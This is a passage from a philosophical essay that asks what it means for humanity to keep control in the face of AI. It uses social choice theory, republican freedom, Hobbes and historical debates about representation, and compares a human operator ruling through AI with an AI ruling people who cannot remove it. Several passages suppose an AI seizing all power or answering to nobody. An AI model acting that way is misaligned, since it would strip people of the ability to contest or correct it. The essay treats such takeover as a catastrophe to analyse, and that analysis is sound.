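Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer as an example of control by humanity. People noticed that the layer was thinning, decided together to ban CFCs, and enforced the bans. The United Nations (2018) reports that the layer is healing and should recover by around mid-century. It credits the treaties with helping "the world" work together, but it thanks particular groups, namely the treaties' parties, scientists, industry and civil society.

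Gray's argument fails here because repairing the ozone layer did not require a species-wide agent. People had damaged the layer by accident, and enough of their governments agreed on a procedure to deliberately stop the damage. Many agents can control something together if they can coordinate, and how much control they have depends on the procedure and on who can block it.

Gray could reply that these were easy cases, and to some extent they were. No government wanted its people to catch smallpox, and giving up CFCs meant finding another refrigerant. With AI, a company or state that holds back may give a rival the advantage it wanted. The smallpox and ozone cases are good evidence that people can sometimes steer what happens to the whole species, but much weaker evidence that they will do so with AI.

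### Is the human species changing the climate?

Scholars of climate change have the same disagreement about the word "humanity". In *The climate of history*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009) argued that humans have become a "geological agent", because there are now so many of them, burning so much fossil fuel, that they affect the planet on the scale of the forces behind past mass extinctions. Some scientists have named a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene, after this change.

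An agent of this kind is only a cause. Emmett and Lekan (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene*, compare it to the bacteria that filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, and nobody would say that the bacteria controlled the atmosphere. Chakrabarty calls the Anthropocene an unintended consequence of human choices, something people "stumbled into", and doesn't claim that humanity is in control either. He also asks who the "we" in such statements could be, since people can infer that they belong to a species but never experience being one.

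In *The geology of mankind*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) object to blaming the species for the fossil economy. They argue that humankind in general neither created it nor keeps it going. Steam power spread because a small group of investors and manufacturers in Britain adopted it without consulting the rest of the species. Calling the result the work of "mankind" hides the people who made the decision and profited from it. Malm and Hornborg think this is bad analysis and also hinders action on the problem.

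Chakrabarty anticipated a version of this objection, and in *Climate and Capital* (2014) he concedes much of its factual basis. About a fifth of humanity, in some twelve or fourteen countries, is responsible for most greenhouse gas emissions so far. But he asks his critics to imagine a fairer world, with the same number of people, in which everyone had grown equally prosperous on cheap fossil fuel. The climate would be worse, because the poor would have emitted far more than they have. He concludes that warming depends on the quantity of greenhouse gas in the air and that inequality does not cause it.

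The thought experiment is convincing about the physics, but it doesn't address Malm and Hornborg's question of who decided. A fairer world might have warmed faster, but its people would have had more say in whether to burn the coal. On the question of control, then, Malm and Hornborg have the better case. Nobody decided on the total growth in emissions. It was the sum of many decisions, and some people made far more of them than others.

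The two sides also disagree about who suffers. Chakrabarty wrote in 2009 that climate change offers "no lifeboats" for the rich, and Malm and Hornborg answered that the rich will always have them. In *Whose Anthropocene*, Chakrabarty (2016) replies that he never meant that everyone would suffer equally. He says the poor will suffer more, but a runaway collapse would also hurt the rich and their grandchildren, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to act. He asks why the rich would do anything about climate change if they could buy their way out of it.

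Whether humanity as a whole can keep control is a good question to ask about AI, because nobody could escape the consequences if AI systems seized all power. Even the richest people would have a selfish reason to prevent that. The people who carried out a human takeover could escape its harms, so fear for themselves may not stop those best placed to attempt one.

Chakrabarty also argues for keeping the word "species" on the grounds that if the rich did have lifeboats, and only they survived a mass extinction, the human species would still have survived. This is true, but it means that the survival of the species doesn't guarantee the survival of most people.

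### What there is to lose

A group can lose something without being a single agent. A village with no council can still lose its well, and each household then loses its water. Chin and colleagues mention critics who say that people can't lose control because they never had it. Those critics would be right if control had to belong to a single agent called humanity, but individual people can have control and lose it.

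The claim that humanity has lost control can mean that many people have lost the influence they each had. Voting, refusing orders, moving away or starting a campaign used to make a difference and no longer does. This loss doesn't require a collective agent to exist. It also comes in degrees, because it can happen to a few people, most people or everyone.

Losing control can also mean losing the capacity to coordinate, even if people have never used it. In 1957, governments had not yet agreed to eradicate smallpox. If some power had made such agreements impossible that year, nobody would have noticed the loss, but smallpox would have killed people whom the later eradication programme saved. Governments' ability to sign treaties on AI is likewise worth something, even if they never sign any.

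People can lose influence over their governments without humanity losing its ability to coordinate, and vice versa. Quarrelling democracies might give citizens plenty of influence at home but have no way to deal with a shared danger. Governments that give their own people little say can also coordinate well. For example, the Soviet Union was a dictatorship, and it proposed the global campaign to eradicate smallpox.

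The operator's subjects can no longer influence her individually, combine against her, or agree on any project she forbids. Yet her world comes closer than ours to having the species-wide agent that Gray says does not exist. It has one set of goals, one person to keep them consistent, and an AI that carries them out everywhere. If a disease like smallpox appeared, she could order its eradication without needing anyone's vote.

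## If a few people control everything, is humanity in control?

An operator who can end a disease by giving an order has more control over the human future than any assembly of governments has ever had. But it would be odd to tell the people she rules that humanity has gained power over its fate just because she is human.

The same difficulty arises in GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post is about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI systems take over work in politics, business and culture, without any AI seizing power on purpose. GideonF asks how this could become permanent even if engineers knew how to build AI systems that shut down on request, and defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability "to meaningfully exert any influence"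 over civilisation. One of the eight routes in the post leads to a dictator whom soldiers, protesters and strikers can no longer threaten. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this route, because the dictator is human and has plenty of influence. GideonF must therefore mean more by "humanity" than one powerful human.

In the comments, David Manheim objected that writers on disempowerment rarely spell out the control humanity is supposed to have now. Manheim described an extreme version, in which anything humanity unanimously chooses will happen, and called even that a bit overstated. Choices with less than unanimous support often fail already. Most citizens of a democracy might want a company to turn off a data centre, but legal protections and procedures mean that they can't reliably make it happen. Another commenter answered that a large majority who cared enough could probably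 get a law passed. Some large majorities would still fail because they included few powerful people, but the commenter thought this had more to do with uneven power among humans than with humans collectively being disempowered.

The distinction sounds reasonable. It also implies that power is very uneven in the operator's world but that humans collectively have lost nothing.

### Three people and an AI

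Suppose humanity consists of three people, A, B and C, who face a yes-or-no question. A *coalition* is any group of one or more of them. It wins if its members can get the answer they agree on, whatever the others do.

| Who rules | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| A alone | A; A and B; A and C; A, B and C |
| The majority | A and B; A and C; B and C; A, B and C |
| An AI that ignores all three | None |

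Under A's dictatorship, everyone acting together gets what they choose, but only because the group includes A. B and C add nothing to its power, and neither would eight billion more people like them. So if humanity is in control whenever its unanimous choice prevails, humanity is in control even under a dictator.

The same thing happens under any system in which some human or group has power and extra support never hurts. If a coalition wins, it still wins after everybody else joins it. We therefore can't use unanimity to distinguish between ways of sharing power among humans, only to rule out systems in which no coalition of humans can win.

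Counting the winning coalitions doesn't distinguish dictatorship from majority rule either, since both have four. But under majority rule, B and C can beat A together. Under the dictatorship, no coalition can win without A, and B never changes the result by joining or leaving one.

Requiring unanimity also leads to a strange result for some AI rulers. An AI might obey people only when every living human asks it for the same thing. Three people might agree, but 8.2 billion never will, if only because newborns can't ask for anything. Under this definition, humanity would still be in control.

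It also matters whether "unanimously chooses" refers to what people want or to what they do. *Human empowerment in an AI society* treats an arms race that no participating nation wanted as a case where everyone is disempowered at once. GideonF describes a similar trap for the owners of automated companies. Each owner can shut down their own AI, and they might all prefer a general shutdown, but each would rather let competitors go first and take their business. They would succeed if they acted together, and GideonF doesn't call their situation permanent as long as they might still learn to coordinate. But their shared wish may go unfulfilled for years, whereas a dictator can carry out a wish she shares with everyone without having to coordinate with anyone. So if "chooses" means "wants", humanity has firmer control under a dictator than under competing owners.

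### Why Arrow needed a rule against dictators

In his 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individuals' rankings of the options into a single ranking for society. He also set out conditions that a reasonable procedure should meet.

One condition is that nobody has fixed the result in advance. Arrow wanted every choice to be possible "if unanimously desired by the group". He calls a procedure "imposed" if society can never prefer one particular option to another, even when every individual does. The AI that ignores A, B and C imposes its choices in this sense.

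Arrow then added a separate condition that there be no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes society's preference, whatever anyone else thinks. The condition was needed because respecting unanimity doesn't rule out a dictator. Dictatorship doesn't count as imposition in Arrow's sense, since society can still choose any option that everyone, including the dictator, wants. Arrow describes dictatorship as a form of social choice "not of a collective character".

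The conditions are incompatible when there are more than two options. Arrow's illustration uses three people choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. Suppose A ranks them in that order, B prefers cold war, then hot war, then disarmament, and C prefers hot war, then disarmament, then cold war. Majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that if a very large number of voters rank three options at random, this happens about 8.8 percent of the time.

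A dictatorship's preferences never form a cycle, because it uses only one person's ranking. This consistency makes the operator look like an agent acting for the whole species, but it comes from leaving out everyone else's views rather than from finding a better way to combine them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Allan Gibbard studied a slightly weaker consistency requirement, under which society can rank A equal to B and B equal to C without ranking A equal to C. He showed that if Arrow's other requirements still hold, apart from the ban on dictators, only oligarchies are possible. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way whenever its members all agree, and in which each member can block any change they oppose. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If the group includes everyone, society can't prefer one option to another when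 even one person prefers the reverse. Every oligarchy respects unanimity, whatever its size.

### Four meanings of "humanity is in control"

The simplest meaning is that *somebody human decides*. Bales seems to have this in mind when counting one person's dictatorial whims as a form of human influence. A different meaning is that *everyone together could get what they want*, which is the unanimity definition. People might also mean that *outcomes follow what most people want*, or that *most people can contest and reverse decisions*, including the decision about who rules. They give these verdicts:

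| Meaning | Dictatorship | Oligarchy | Democracy | Rule by an AI that answers to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody human decides | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone together could get what they want | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcomes follow what most people want | If the dictator allows it | If the oligarchs allow it | Often | If the AI allows it |
| Most people can contest and reverse decisions | No | No | Yes, with delays | No |

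The table assumes a large population. With three people, an oligarchy of two is already a majority.

Whether most people get what they want can depend on the ruler's character. A dictator could commission weekly polls and do whatever the majority favoured, and so could an AI. Outcomes can also match people's wishes by coincidence. Suppose a society votes on many questions, and the share in favour of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Majority rule would then give the average person the answer they wanted 75 percent of the time. A dictator picked at random, who consulted nobody, would do so about 67 percent of the time, because people in the same society often agree. An AI that tossed a coin would do so 50 percent of the time. Real dictators are not picked at random, but the example shows how most people could get what they want most of the time without having any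 control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the reverse case. A man called Zelig sits on a committee of three that votes by majority, and he copies the opinions of whoever sits beside him. The two of them always form a majority, so Zelig always gets what he "wants" and fits Arrow's definition of a dictator. But he has no power, because his neighbour's views determine his own. To find out who is in control, we need to know whose change of mind would change the outcome, and whether anyone else could prevent that.

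Following most people's wishes also differs from letting them reverse decisions. Suppose 60 percent of the world votes to make the operator ruler for life, with no way to remove her. Most people get what they want that day, but ten years later 90 percent of them may regret it and be unable to undo it. In Manheim's data centre example, by contrast, the majority doesn't get its way this year because the law protects the company, but it may be able to change the law. If the law protects people's votes or their right to protest, this kind of delay can even help them keep the power to reverse decisions.

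People can have the ability to contest decisions without making all of them. An AI might run every ministry but step down if an ordinary majority dismissed it. Most people could then reverse decisions, even though humans made few of them. If control means being able to contest decisions, humanity could be in control under an AI government but not under a human ruler whose decisions most people couldn't contest.

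The answers also depend on what is being controlled. Vladimir Nesov, replying to GideonF, asked which civilisation humans would need to influence. They might fully govern a human civilisation with plenty of resources while AI systems ran a larger one around it. Most people could then contest decisions about human affairs but not about the rest of the galaxy. That would be a loss of control over the galaxy, though B and C might not count it as one.

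### What B and C can do

Without A, B and C can form three coalitions: B alone, C alone, and the two together. All three lose both under A's dictatorship and under the AI. Only coalitions that include A do better under A than under the AI, and B and C can't make A join. So if control means being able to contest and reverse decisions, B and C have none under either a human dictator or an AI.

This doesn't mean that B and C would live equally well under either ruler, since A might be much kinder than the AI, or much crueller. B and C might also hope to change A's mind. But an AI might listen to arguments too, and one commenter on GideonF's post imagined an AI that won a struggle for power and then gave some decisions back to humans. Either ruler could return power to B and C, but B and C couldn't force either one to do it.

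Only A's control really differs between the two cases. Under A's dictatorship, humans stay in control only as long as A wants to keep deciding. GideonF describes a dictator who would rather leave power to a trusted AI than to a human successor. Another ruler might come to think that AI systems deserve to run civilisation. B and C could vote against such a handover under majority rule, but a dictator could end human control alone, and nobody else's objections would have any effect.

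### Adding up everyone's influence

It may still seem that humanity has more control under A than under the AI, because A has some and the AI's subjects have none. One way to measure this is to add up what mathematicians call each voter's influence, the chance that changing their vote would change the outcome when everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. A dictator's influence is 1, the maximum, as O'Donnell (2014) notes in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*. B and C have none, so the total under A is 1. Under majority rule, each of the three has an influence of one half, so the total is 1.5. Under the AI, the total is zero.

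*The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) explains that the total is also the average number of pivotal voters. If three voters each decide by flipping a coin, there are eight equally likely outcomes. In two of them all three voters agree, so nobody is pivotal. In the other six the vote is two to one, and both voters on the winning side are pivotal. The average is therefore six-eighths of 2, or 1.5.

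For 8.2 billion voters under majority rule, the total is about 72,000, averaged across decisions. In about one decision in 57,000, the margin is a single vote and some 4.1 billion people are pivotal, while in all the others nobody is.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that if extra support never hurts an option, total influence also equals the average lead of the people who got the result they voted for over those who didn't. Majority rule gives the largest possible lead, about 72,000 people. Under a dictatorship the average lead is one person, the dictator, because everyone else agrees with her only half the time. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* also shows that total influence is at least 1 under any rule that gives yes and no equal chances, so a dictatorship has the lowest total possible for such a rule.

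The scores are zero for the AI, 1 for the dictator and 72,000 for the majority, which makes dictatorship look almost the same as AI rule. But the 72,000 depends heavily on treating votes as coin tosses. If every yes share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the majority's score is exactly 1, the same as the dictator's. If the forecast yes share is centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the score is about 8. If everyone is known to lean slightly towards yes, it is practically zero.

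A higher total isn't always better, either. If yes won whenever the number of yes votes was odd, every voter would be pivotal every time, for a total of 8.2 billion, but nobody could tell which way to vote to get what they wanted.

Total influence is therefore a poor measure of how much control humanity has. How a system divides influence, unlike the total, doesn't depend on the assumptions. Majority rule divides it equally, whatever the total. A dictatorship gives all of it to one person, and each of her subjects has none, as they would under the AI.

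### A kind master is still a master

Bales takes from Pettit the view that even a kind ruler can dominate people, which is based on Pettit's theory of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

Pettit starts from Isaiah Berlin's idea that a free choice is like a set of open doors. Every door has to be open, even the ones a person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to love prison. Pettit adds that there must not be a doorkeeper who can close a door whenever he likes. If there is one, people walk through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this power standby control, and a doorkeeper has it even if he never closes a door.

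The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be fairly free, and one who learned to avoid trouble by reading his master's moods would become freer as he got better at it. Many people find that hard to accept. A kinder master would improve the slaves' lives, but they would become freer only if his power over them were limited.

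The operator is such a doorkeeper for the whole world, and so is a kind AI if it is an agent with a will of its own. Pettit holds that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree in the relevant sense. Natural obstacles can leave people unable to do things, but they don't dominate anyone. An AI ruler with no will would be more like a natural obstacle, and its subjects might be helpless without being dominated. On Pettit's view, a human dictator would then be worse for freedom than the AI, though perhaps not worse in other ways.

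Pettit wants people to share control over their government equally so that they are protected from it. He thinks this requires laws that limit officials' power, ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and elections for the main offices. Some people will still lose on any given law. Pettit's test is whether they have reason to see a defeat as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent power. The demand that most people be able to reverse decisions doesn't include this protection. If B and C always voted together to take A's property, most people would be in control, but A would have little reason to see the result as tough luck.

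### Do good outcomes matter more?

Many people would reply that they care more about how their lives go than about who could interfere with them. The operator might cure cancer, while a democracy might blunder into a nuclear war. Someone whose child is ill could reasonably prefer the operator.

Some critics, starting with William Paley in 1785, have argued that freedom from domination is only security against interference. If so, a master who could be relied on never to interfere would give people everything they should want. Others point out that dependence can be good, since children usually benefit from depending on their parents' goodwill. The encyclopedia also describes a community whose rules are fair and known to everyone but cover every tiny detail of life. Nobody there has arbitrary power, yet few people would want to live there.

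These are good reasons not to treat freedom from domination as the only value, and Pettit agrees that there are others. But they don't show that the operator's subjects are in control. A patient under anaesthetic may be well cared for, and may have been right to agree to the operation, without having any control over it. Childhood is a good example of benign dependence partly because it ends, whereas the subjects' dependence on the operator never would.

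People who care only about outcomes should still want some way to remove a bad ruler, unless they are very sure that the ruler will stay good. They also have a reason to value other people's judgement. Mossel describes Condorcet's 1785 result that a majority becomes more reliable as more people vote, provided one option is better and each voter independently has more than an even chance of recognising it. If everyone, including the ruler, is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three voters is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Real voters often share the same mistakes, which weakens the argument considerably, and a superintelligence might be right more often than all of them. That would be a reason to take its advice, but people can do so and still keep the ability to refuse it.

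Caring about outcomes doesn't favour human rule as such either. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. If a kind AI took over from the dictator, a human would no longer be in charge, but nearly everyone might be better off. We can't assume that human rulers would be kinder than AI rulers just because they are human, since that is partly a question for evidence.

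### Which meaning makes losing control a catastrophe?

If an AI that answers to nobody and doesn't care what people want were in charge, humanity would not be in control in any of the four senses, so people who warn about AI takeover don't have to choose among them. Not choosing becomes a problem when someone concludes that a plan avoids what those warnings were about because it keeps AI under human control.

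That depends on what made the takeover frightening. For someone who mainly wants humans to decide the future, it is enough that some human does. They might reasonably care that human art or religion goes on shaping civilisation, and hope that even a tyrant would share some of that culture. But that is a hope about what the tyrant wants. It gives no reason to think that anyone else could do anything if she turned out to hate art.

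Most people who fear losing control are probably imagining a ruler they can't remove, making decisions about their work, safety and children that they can't appeal. They have that problem whether the ruler is a human or an AI. To call it a catastrophe only when the ruler is an AI, they would need to point to some other difference, such as how a human would treat them.

If control means being able to contest and reverse decisions, many people don't have it now. Citizens of a dictatorship can't vote out their ruler, and even in democracies some groups lose nearly every time. So humanity is only partly in control today, as Manheim's critics of the disempowerment argument might say. That is a reason to want more control, but the control people do have is still worth something. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and none of them rules the whole world. The operator rules everyone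 and doesn't need people to carry out her orders, so her subjects would lose even if they all joined together.

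## Can a few people rule on everyone's behalf?

The operator might grant that nobody can overrule her and still deny that humanity has lost control. She could argue that she acts for her subjects, as a lawyer acts for a client. People often accept such arrangements. The delegates who backed the smallpox programme in 1966 voted on behalf of whole countries, and most of the people they represented probably never heard about the vote. Eight billion people can't draft a treaty together, so if humanity is to decide anything, a few people must do most of the deciding. Perhaps a small group, or even one person, could exercise control on humanity's behalf.

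### Hobbes's covenant

Thomas Hobbes gave the boldest version of this argument in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after a civil war in which Parliament had executed the English king. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he distinguishes the *author* of an action, who owns it, from the *actor*, who carries it out with the author's permission. If a woman authorises an agent to sell her house, the sale binds her as if she had signed the papers herself.

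Hobbes thought that a crowd becomes a single agent in the same way. Its members are not naturally one agent, but if each of them authorises the same representative, whatever the representative does counts as the act of them all. Hobbes could therefore accept Gray's claim that there is no species-wide agent and reply that people could create one by agreement.

Hobbes sets out the agreement in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. Everyone tells everyone else, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or this assembly, provided that you do the same. Hobbes thought nothing weaker would keep the peace. Bees and ants cooperate without a ruler, but people compete for honour, and many think they could govern better than their ruler. He wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people's promises to behave need someone with the power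 to enforce them.

In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign's acts count as the acts of all his subjects, including those who voted against him, so a subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is complaining about his own act. Hobbes says that anyone who refuses to accept the vote stays in a state of war with the others, who may kill him without injustice. He also argues that subjects can't depose the sovereign for breaking their agreement, because they made it with one another and the sovereign promised them nothing.

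Hobbes had a serious reason for going this far. If the subjects say the ruler has broken his terms and the ruler denies it, somebody has to judge between them. If nobody stands above them both, they will fight. Hobbes thought the worst a government could do to its people was "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) beside the miseries of civil war.

If everyone alive made this agreement and chose the operator, Hobbes would conclude that humanity was acting through her. But nobody in the story chose her. Hobbes held that someone who falsely claims authority commits only himself, so she can't make her subjects the authors of her acts by announcing that she represents them. She could still become their sovereign by conquering them, because Hobbes also held that people who submit to a victor in exchange for their lives have authorised the victor's rule. If authorisation can be obtained by threatening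 people with death, it is no evidence that they had a real choice.

Hobbes's reassurance about bad rulers also fails for the operator. He argued that sovereigns gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". A seventeenth-century king needed healthy soldiers and solvent taxpayers. The operator's strength comes from her AI, so she would be just as strong if her subjects were ill and poor.

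### Authorisation, accountability and interests

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1964) called Hobbes's definition of representation one-sided because it leaves the representative free to act, while the people represented are bound by the result and responsible for it. Her book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still a common starting point for the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. In the book she distinguishes several meanings of representation, three of which can serve as tests of a claim to rule on others' behalf. *Authorisation* concerns how representatives get their position, for example by winning an election. *Accountability* concerns whether the people they represent can punish or remove them. *Substantive representation* concerns whether they act in those people's interests.

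Serving people well, being chosen by them and being accountable to them often don't go together. A guardian may look after a small child very well, although the child didn't choose her and can't dismiss her. A president in a final term won an election but will never have to face another. Politicians whom voters could easily remove may still serve them badly if the voters don't notice.

A ruler can serve people's interests without their doing anything, so good service alone gives them no control. Authorising a ruler gives people a say at the time, but if they can't withdraw that authority, they have no control afterwards. They keep some control only if the ruler is accountable to them.

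According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks that people rely too much on punishing representatives. Punishment often doesn't work, and picking someone who already shares your aims can be more efficient than monitoring someone who doesn't. Such a representative should explain her decisions and, ideally, answer questions about them. This is a good argument for choosing representatives carefully and then giving them some freedom. But it assumes that somebody else chooses the representative, whereas the operator chose herself. Mansbridge also keeps punishment as a fallback, which the operator's subjects don't have.

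### A Parliament that Americans didn't elect

In 1765 the British Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed newspapers and legal documents in the American colonies. The colonies elected no members of Parliament. Both sides accepted that Parliament could tax British subjects only if they consented through their representatives, so they argued about whether the colonists had any representatives.

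Thomas Whately, the Treasury official who drafted the Stamp Act, argued in *The Regulations Lately Made* (1765) that Parliament represented the American colonists even though they couldn't vote for its members. Nine-tenths of the people in Britain had no vote either. Leeds, Birmingham and Manchester, each bigger than any town in the colonies, elected nobody. Women couldn't vote, and neither could rich merchants without the right kind of property. Parliament still taxed them all, and Whately thought it could do so because each member represented the whole of the commons rather than the place that elected him. He wrote of British subjects that "none are actually, all are virtually represented in Parliament". If members represented only the places that elected them, Old Sarum, a nearly deserted borough with two members, would enjoy liberties that Birmingham lacked.

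In Pitkin's terms, Whately claimed that Parliament served the colonists' interests, or at least had a duty to. But the colonists hadn't authorised Parliament and couldn't remove it.

In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765), the Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany called virtual representation of the colonies "a mere cobweb", but he thought that voteless people in Birmingham might reasonably count as virtually represented. They had voters among their neighbours, friends and relations, and could become voters themselves if they acquired the required property. Above all, a law that oppressed them would also oppress voters and members of Parliament.

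The colonists had none of this protection. However much land an American owned, he couldn't vote without moving to Britain. A tax on America might not affect a single English voter, and it might even be popular in England because it reduced what Parliament had to raise at home. Dulany admitted that ruining the colonies would eventually hurt Britain, but he thought few voters would bother to work out why.

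This is a better account of virtual representation than Whately's, because it explains when the arrangement might work. A ruler who doesn't answer to you may still treat you decently if whatever hurts you also hurts the people he does answer to.

What happened next fits it quite well. Colonists boycotted British goods, British merchants who were losing business petitioned Parliament, and in 1766 Parliament repealed the Act. The colonists' complaints had more influence once people in Britain were suffering too. But Parliament declared at the same time that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever", and the next year it taxed them again. War broke out in 1775. The war doesn't prove the argument wrong, but the argument didn't last in Britain either. In 1832 Parliament abolished Old Sarum's seats and gave members to Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds.

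### Men's votes and women's interests

Whately had mentioned women only as another group that Parliament taxed without their votes. The philosopher James Mill gave a reason for leaving them out. In his essay on government, first published in 1820, he argued that people with power over others will use it for their own benefit. Voters must therefore have the same interests as the community, or they will elect a government that exploits everyone else. But Mill thought that people could do without votes if their interests were "indisputably included in those of other individuals", as he put it in the passage reproduced by the Online Library of Liberty. He meant children and nearly all women, since most women had a father or husband.

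The Irish socialist William Thompson replied with *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). Only his name was on the book, but he had written it with Anna Wheeler, who had left an abusive marriage, and he considered it their joint property, according to Duke University Libraries' *Anna Wheeler*. Thompson told Wheeler in the introductory letter that he had only tried to arrange her thoughts.

Thompson and Wheeler used Mill's own premise to argue against him. If people abuse whatever power they have, husbands will abuse their power over their wives, and the law of the time gave husbands a lot of power, including control of most of a wife's property. Many women had no living father or husband, so there was nobody whose interests could include theirs. And even if a couple's interests were identical, that would not justify denying the vote to the wife rather than the husband.

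The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the same passage in 1829, asking whether a Turk had the same interests as the girls in his harem. Mill would have laughed at the claim that a king needed no check because he shared his people's interests, and Macaulay thought the claim about husbands was no better. Yet he wasn't campaigning for women's votes. He believed that a respectable Englishman usually did share his wife's interests, because people enjoy being loved and are less selfish than Mill thought. He also thought that even absolute kings hold back somewhat, out of shame and fear of resistance.

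If Macaulay is right, powerful people sometimes do look after those who can't remove them, so we shouldn't assume the operator would be cruel. But one of his two restraints depends on subjects being able to resist. An army of obedient machines would remove that restraint, leaving only the operator's sense of shame to hold her back.

Parliaments elected only by men did improve the law for women, which is some evidence for Mill's view. An act of 1870 let married women keep their earnings, and another in 1882 let them keep their other property. But the first act came fifty years after Mill's essay and gave wives only some of the rights husbands already had. Women in Britain didn't get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. If men's votes had covered women's interests, women wouldn't have had to spend so long persuading men to change the law.

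### Will all forty million Germans govern?

Mill and his critics argued about whether one group could speak for another. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin thought the problem would remain even if the rulers came from the group they spoke for. Karl Marx wanted the workers to become the ruling class. Bakunin asked whom they would rule, and whether all of the roughly forty million Germans would be members of the government.

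Marx copied out Bakunin's questions in 1874 and 1875 and wrote replies between them. The notes appeared in 1926, long after his death, as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*. When Bakunin asked whether all forty million Germans would be members of the government, Marx answered "Certainly!", because the whole thing would begin with each local commune governing itself. He also asked whether a whole trade union sits on its own executive committee. He thought the character of an election depends on the economic position of the voters. Once classes had disappeared, he argued, running common affairs would be a matter of business "that gives no one domination".

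Bakunin predicted that workers who became governors would stop being workers and would look down on the rest from the height of the state. Marx replied that a factory owner doesn't stop being a capitalist when he joins the town council. The comparison doesn't help Marx much, because the owner keeps his factory, and with it a capitalist's interests. A worker who becomes a full-time minister gives up the job that gave him a worker's interests and gains an interest in staying a minister. A union can deal with this by voting its committee out, but then its members are protected by the committee's accountability, not by its past work in the factory.

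The nearest thing to a test came in Russia. The Bolsheviks seized power in the workers' name in 1917, lost an election for a national assembly a few weeks later, and shut the assembly down in January 1918 after it had met for one day. In 1921 they crushed a revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, where sailors were demanding new elections to the workers' councils. Bakunin's worry about what rulers do once their supporters can't dismiss them still stands, even if Russia wasn't a fair test of Marx's economic theory. Marx thought the revolution he described could succeed only in a country with a large industrial working class, and most Russians were peasants.

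Elections don't guarantee that a few people can rule on everyone's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on governments that hold regular elections without massive fraud but misuse state resources and harass the opposition. Citizens can vote against these governments, though not on equal terms.

### Whose power over nature?

C. S. Lewis made a similar complaint about the word "Man" in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). People at the time spoke of Man's conquest of Nature, but Lewis argued that this power belonged to some people, who might or might not let others share it. The same person who benefits from aeroplanes and radio is also a target for bombs and propaganda. Lewis concluded that Man's power over Nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". A human takeover would be much the same, with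 AI as the instrument.

This goes too far as a claim about technology in general. People vaccinated against smallpox gained a protection that nobody could later withdraw. Lewis also gives contraception as an example, since the living can use it to decide who will be born and, through selective breeding, what those people will be like. Some governments sterilised people by force in his lifetime, but contraception has mostly spread power by letting individuals make choices about their own lives.

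His point about people not yet born is harder to answer. They can't authorise anyone or vote anyone out, so they depend on the living to consider their interests. Until now this has mattered less than it might, because each generation eventually loses control to the next. Lewis imagined this ending when a small group, whom he called the Conditioners, learned to give everyone after them whatever values they liked. Earlier teachers passed on values that they had to live by themselves, whereas the Conditioners would stand outside all values and choose among them. He thought this would leave them with only their own impulses to go on, so it would be a matter of luck whether they were kind.

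Many philosophers would reject that last step. People can care about others all their lives without believing that moral truths exist independently of human minds. But the Conditioners' power would be just as worrying if they were kind. Someone who could shape what people want could win every election and receive sincere thanks for every decision. Her subjects could have a good constitution and a free vote, but their power to authorise or remove her would be worthless because she would already have decided how they would use it.

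### Companies that promise to serve humanity

People at a few companies decide how to build the most powerful AI, and some of these companies claim to act for everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A *fiduciary duty* is a duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must when looking after a child's inheritance. OpenAI also promised to use whatever influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

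OpenAI closely resembles Whately. It claims to serve people's interests, but humanity didn't give it the job. A child whose trustee steals their inheritance can usually sue, but humanity can't take OpenAI to court. OpenAI also decides for itself which concentrations of power are undue.

OpenAI has some outside accountability. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025. Both are elected, so OpenAI answers indirectly to voters in two states that have about half a percent of the world's people.

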